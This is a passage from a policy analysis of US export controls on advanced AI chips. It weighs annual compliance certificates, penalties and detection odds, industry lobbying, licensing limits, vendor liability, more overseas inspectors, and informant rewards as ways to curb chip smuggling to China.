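An annual certificate would change few of these penalties, since the maximum fine for an illegal sale is the same whether or not the vendor also lied about it. It would affect a dishonest vendor mainly by raising the chance of getting caught. If that chance rose from 10 to 15 percent, the average fine at the maximum rate would rise from 20 to 30 percent of the sale's value. On average, the vendor would still profit from a sale with a 50 percent margin, but no longer from one with a 25 percent margin.

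### Useful records and false comfort

Certificates could help even if they deterred nobody. Applied Materials (2026) attributes its shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations. If that is true, a larger fine might not have stopped the shipments, because the company did not think it was breaking the law. A yearly question about goods sent to Entity List companies through other countries might have led someone at the company to consult a lawyer.

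The settlement requires Applied Materials to audit its export compliance and make annual certifications to BIS in connection with the audits. BIS is therefore already using annual certification, though for a company it has caught, and with certifications backed by audits. According to Mondaq, the audits are internal, so their reliability depends heavily on how independent the company's auditors are.

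Written records also make prosecution easier. If a vendor lists a server's serial number, buyer and address each year, and the server turns up in Shenzhen, investigators can start with the listed buyer and address. They can also use the filings to show what the vendor claimed to know on a particular date, even if its staff left no text messages like those in the Super Micro indictment.

The opposite worry is that certificates give false comfort and shift blame. A distributor holds the reseller's written promise, the vendor holds the distributor's, and BIS holds the vendor's. If the chips disappear, each of them has a document showing that someone else was responsible, and the reseller may no longer exist. The danger is greater if officials treat a certificate as a reason to inspect less, as American customs did with its trusted importers.

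If the rules are too weak, a vendor can also sell through a loophole and still truthfully certify that it complied. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits.

Which side is right depends largely on whether the form asks for facts that BIS can check.

### Who argues what about the cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association represents companies that earn more than 99 percent of the American chip industry's revenue. It says that roughly 70 percent of the industry's revenue comes from overseas, and that export controls are pushing foreign customers towards other suppliers. In 2025 it asked the government to study whether past restrictions had achieved their aims. The request is reasonable, even though the association's members want to sell more chips.

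But the 70 percent covers chips of all kinds, and the association was complaining about export controls in general. A certificate need not block or delay a sale. Even Grunewald's proposed audits would cost only about $10 a server, and few customers would switch suppliers to save that. Some might switch to avoid American inspectors and tracking software.

Huang argues that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, which Nvidia sells. He adds that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply. Mandatory tracking might help Nvidia against smaller competitors, because the company has already developed tracking software.

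The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) does not include the chip bills among the provisions it highlights for support, though this is not the same as opposing them. The Chamber supports extending a law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks. Vendors could share the names of suspicious buyers in a similar way, which businesses would probably prefer to signing a statement that exposes them to fines. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, is more openly protective of the chip industry. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he urges Congress to pass a defence bill that does not harm the industry.

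Law firms and compliance consultants earn money from new duties whether or not the duties work. Wiley Rein's alert on the November rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, advises companies to review and update their compliance procedures, which is sensible advice but also a service that law firms sell.

Advocates of stricter controls worry more about the harm from smuggling. FDD Action argues that BIS can't keep up without technology and mandatory reports. The group also quotes Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap will grow to seventeen times by 2027. If he is right, a buyer who leaves Nvidia for Huawei to avoid paperwork will get much less computing power. Burga, of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, takes the competition argument more seriously.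 He warns that broad restrictions encourage foreign companies to redesign their products without American parts.

The congressional sponsors have made some concessions on cost. Huizenga's June amendment, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026), would make the Commerce Department analyse the cost of chip security mechanisms, consult companies and recommend mechanisms that are "cost-effective". Other lawmakers are more concerned about trust. At the December hearing, transcribed by Hendrix, Tim Scott asked whether companies could handle America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

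In estimating the Chip Security Act's cost to business, CBO does not count conditions on a licence as a "mandate", because there is no presumption that exporters will get a licence. It does count the requests for information from companies that don't need a licence. Its figure for the cost of the mandate could therefore be small even if licence holders had to spend a great deal.

### Other ways to stop the same chips

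If every sale needed a licence, an official could refuse a sale before the chips shipped. But officials decide most applications from documents, so false papers can fool them too. Licensing would also make honest buyers wait.

Burga proposes a compromise based on an exemption in the January 2025 rules, which BIS has since rescinded. It would cut the number of H100s that a customer in a higher-risk country could receive each year without a licence from 1,700 to 200, unless the chips had security features approved by BIS. Exporters would report regularly on whether the features still worked. A smuggler who wanted 2,400 ordinary chips in a year would then need twelve shell companies instead of two. At $5,000 each, the twelve companies would cost only $60,000, very little compared with the $60 million worth of chips, but BIS would be more likely to notice twelve new companies than two.

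Burga's precedent is a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. The major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard. This suggests vendors will add security features in return for easier exports. But unlike encrypted data, which is useless to a thief without the key, a smuggled chip that only reports its location can still train a model.

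Congress could also make vendors pay whenever their chips turned up in China, whether or not they were at fault. Some lawmakers want less than this. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports on a House member who wants the government to enforce a Biden-era rule so that chipmakers check their customers adequately. Liability would leave the vendor to decide how much checking was worthwhile. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the Malaysian company will divert its 800 chips, worth $20 million, and a 25 percent chance that BIS would then find out and fine the vendor $40 million. The vendor's expected loss is:

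0.05 × 0.25 × $40,000,000 = $500,000

If a site visit cut the risk of diversion by a tenth, it would save the vendor $50,000 on average, far more than the $3,000 or so that Grunewald's figures imply for a visit. But a vendor that found a diversion would also have evidence that could get it fined, so it might prefer not to look. To counter this, BIS would have to waive most of the liability for vendors that reported quickly. Vendors might also refuse to serve small new companies, including honest ones.

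More inspectors would raise the chance of catching smugglers who never file a certificate. Officers abroad have recently averaged about 147 checks each a year, so 100 more officers could do some 14,700 at that pace. If each officer cost $1 million a year with travel and support, which is a guess, the total would be $100 million, less than a quarter of the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS. The officers would still need permission to enter foreign data centres.

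Rewards for informants could expose schemes that inspectors would miss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a similar programme for chip smuggling. At the SEC's rates, the reward on a fine the size of Applied Materials' would be between $25 million and $76 million, which might persuade a warehouse worker who had helped set up dummy servers to report the scheme. If the offender were a shell company that paid no fine, the government would have to find the money for the reward elsewhere. Investigators would also have to sort through false tips. An annual certificate with specific claims would help them, because an informant could say which claim was false and where to find the proof.
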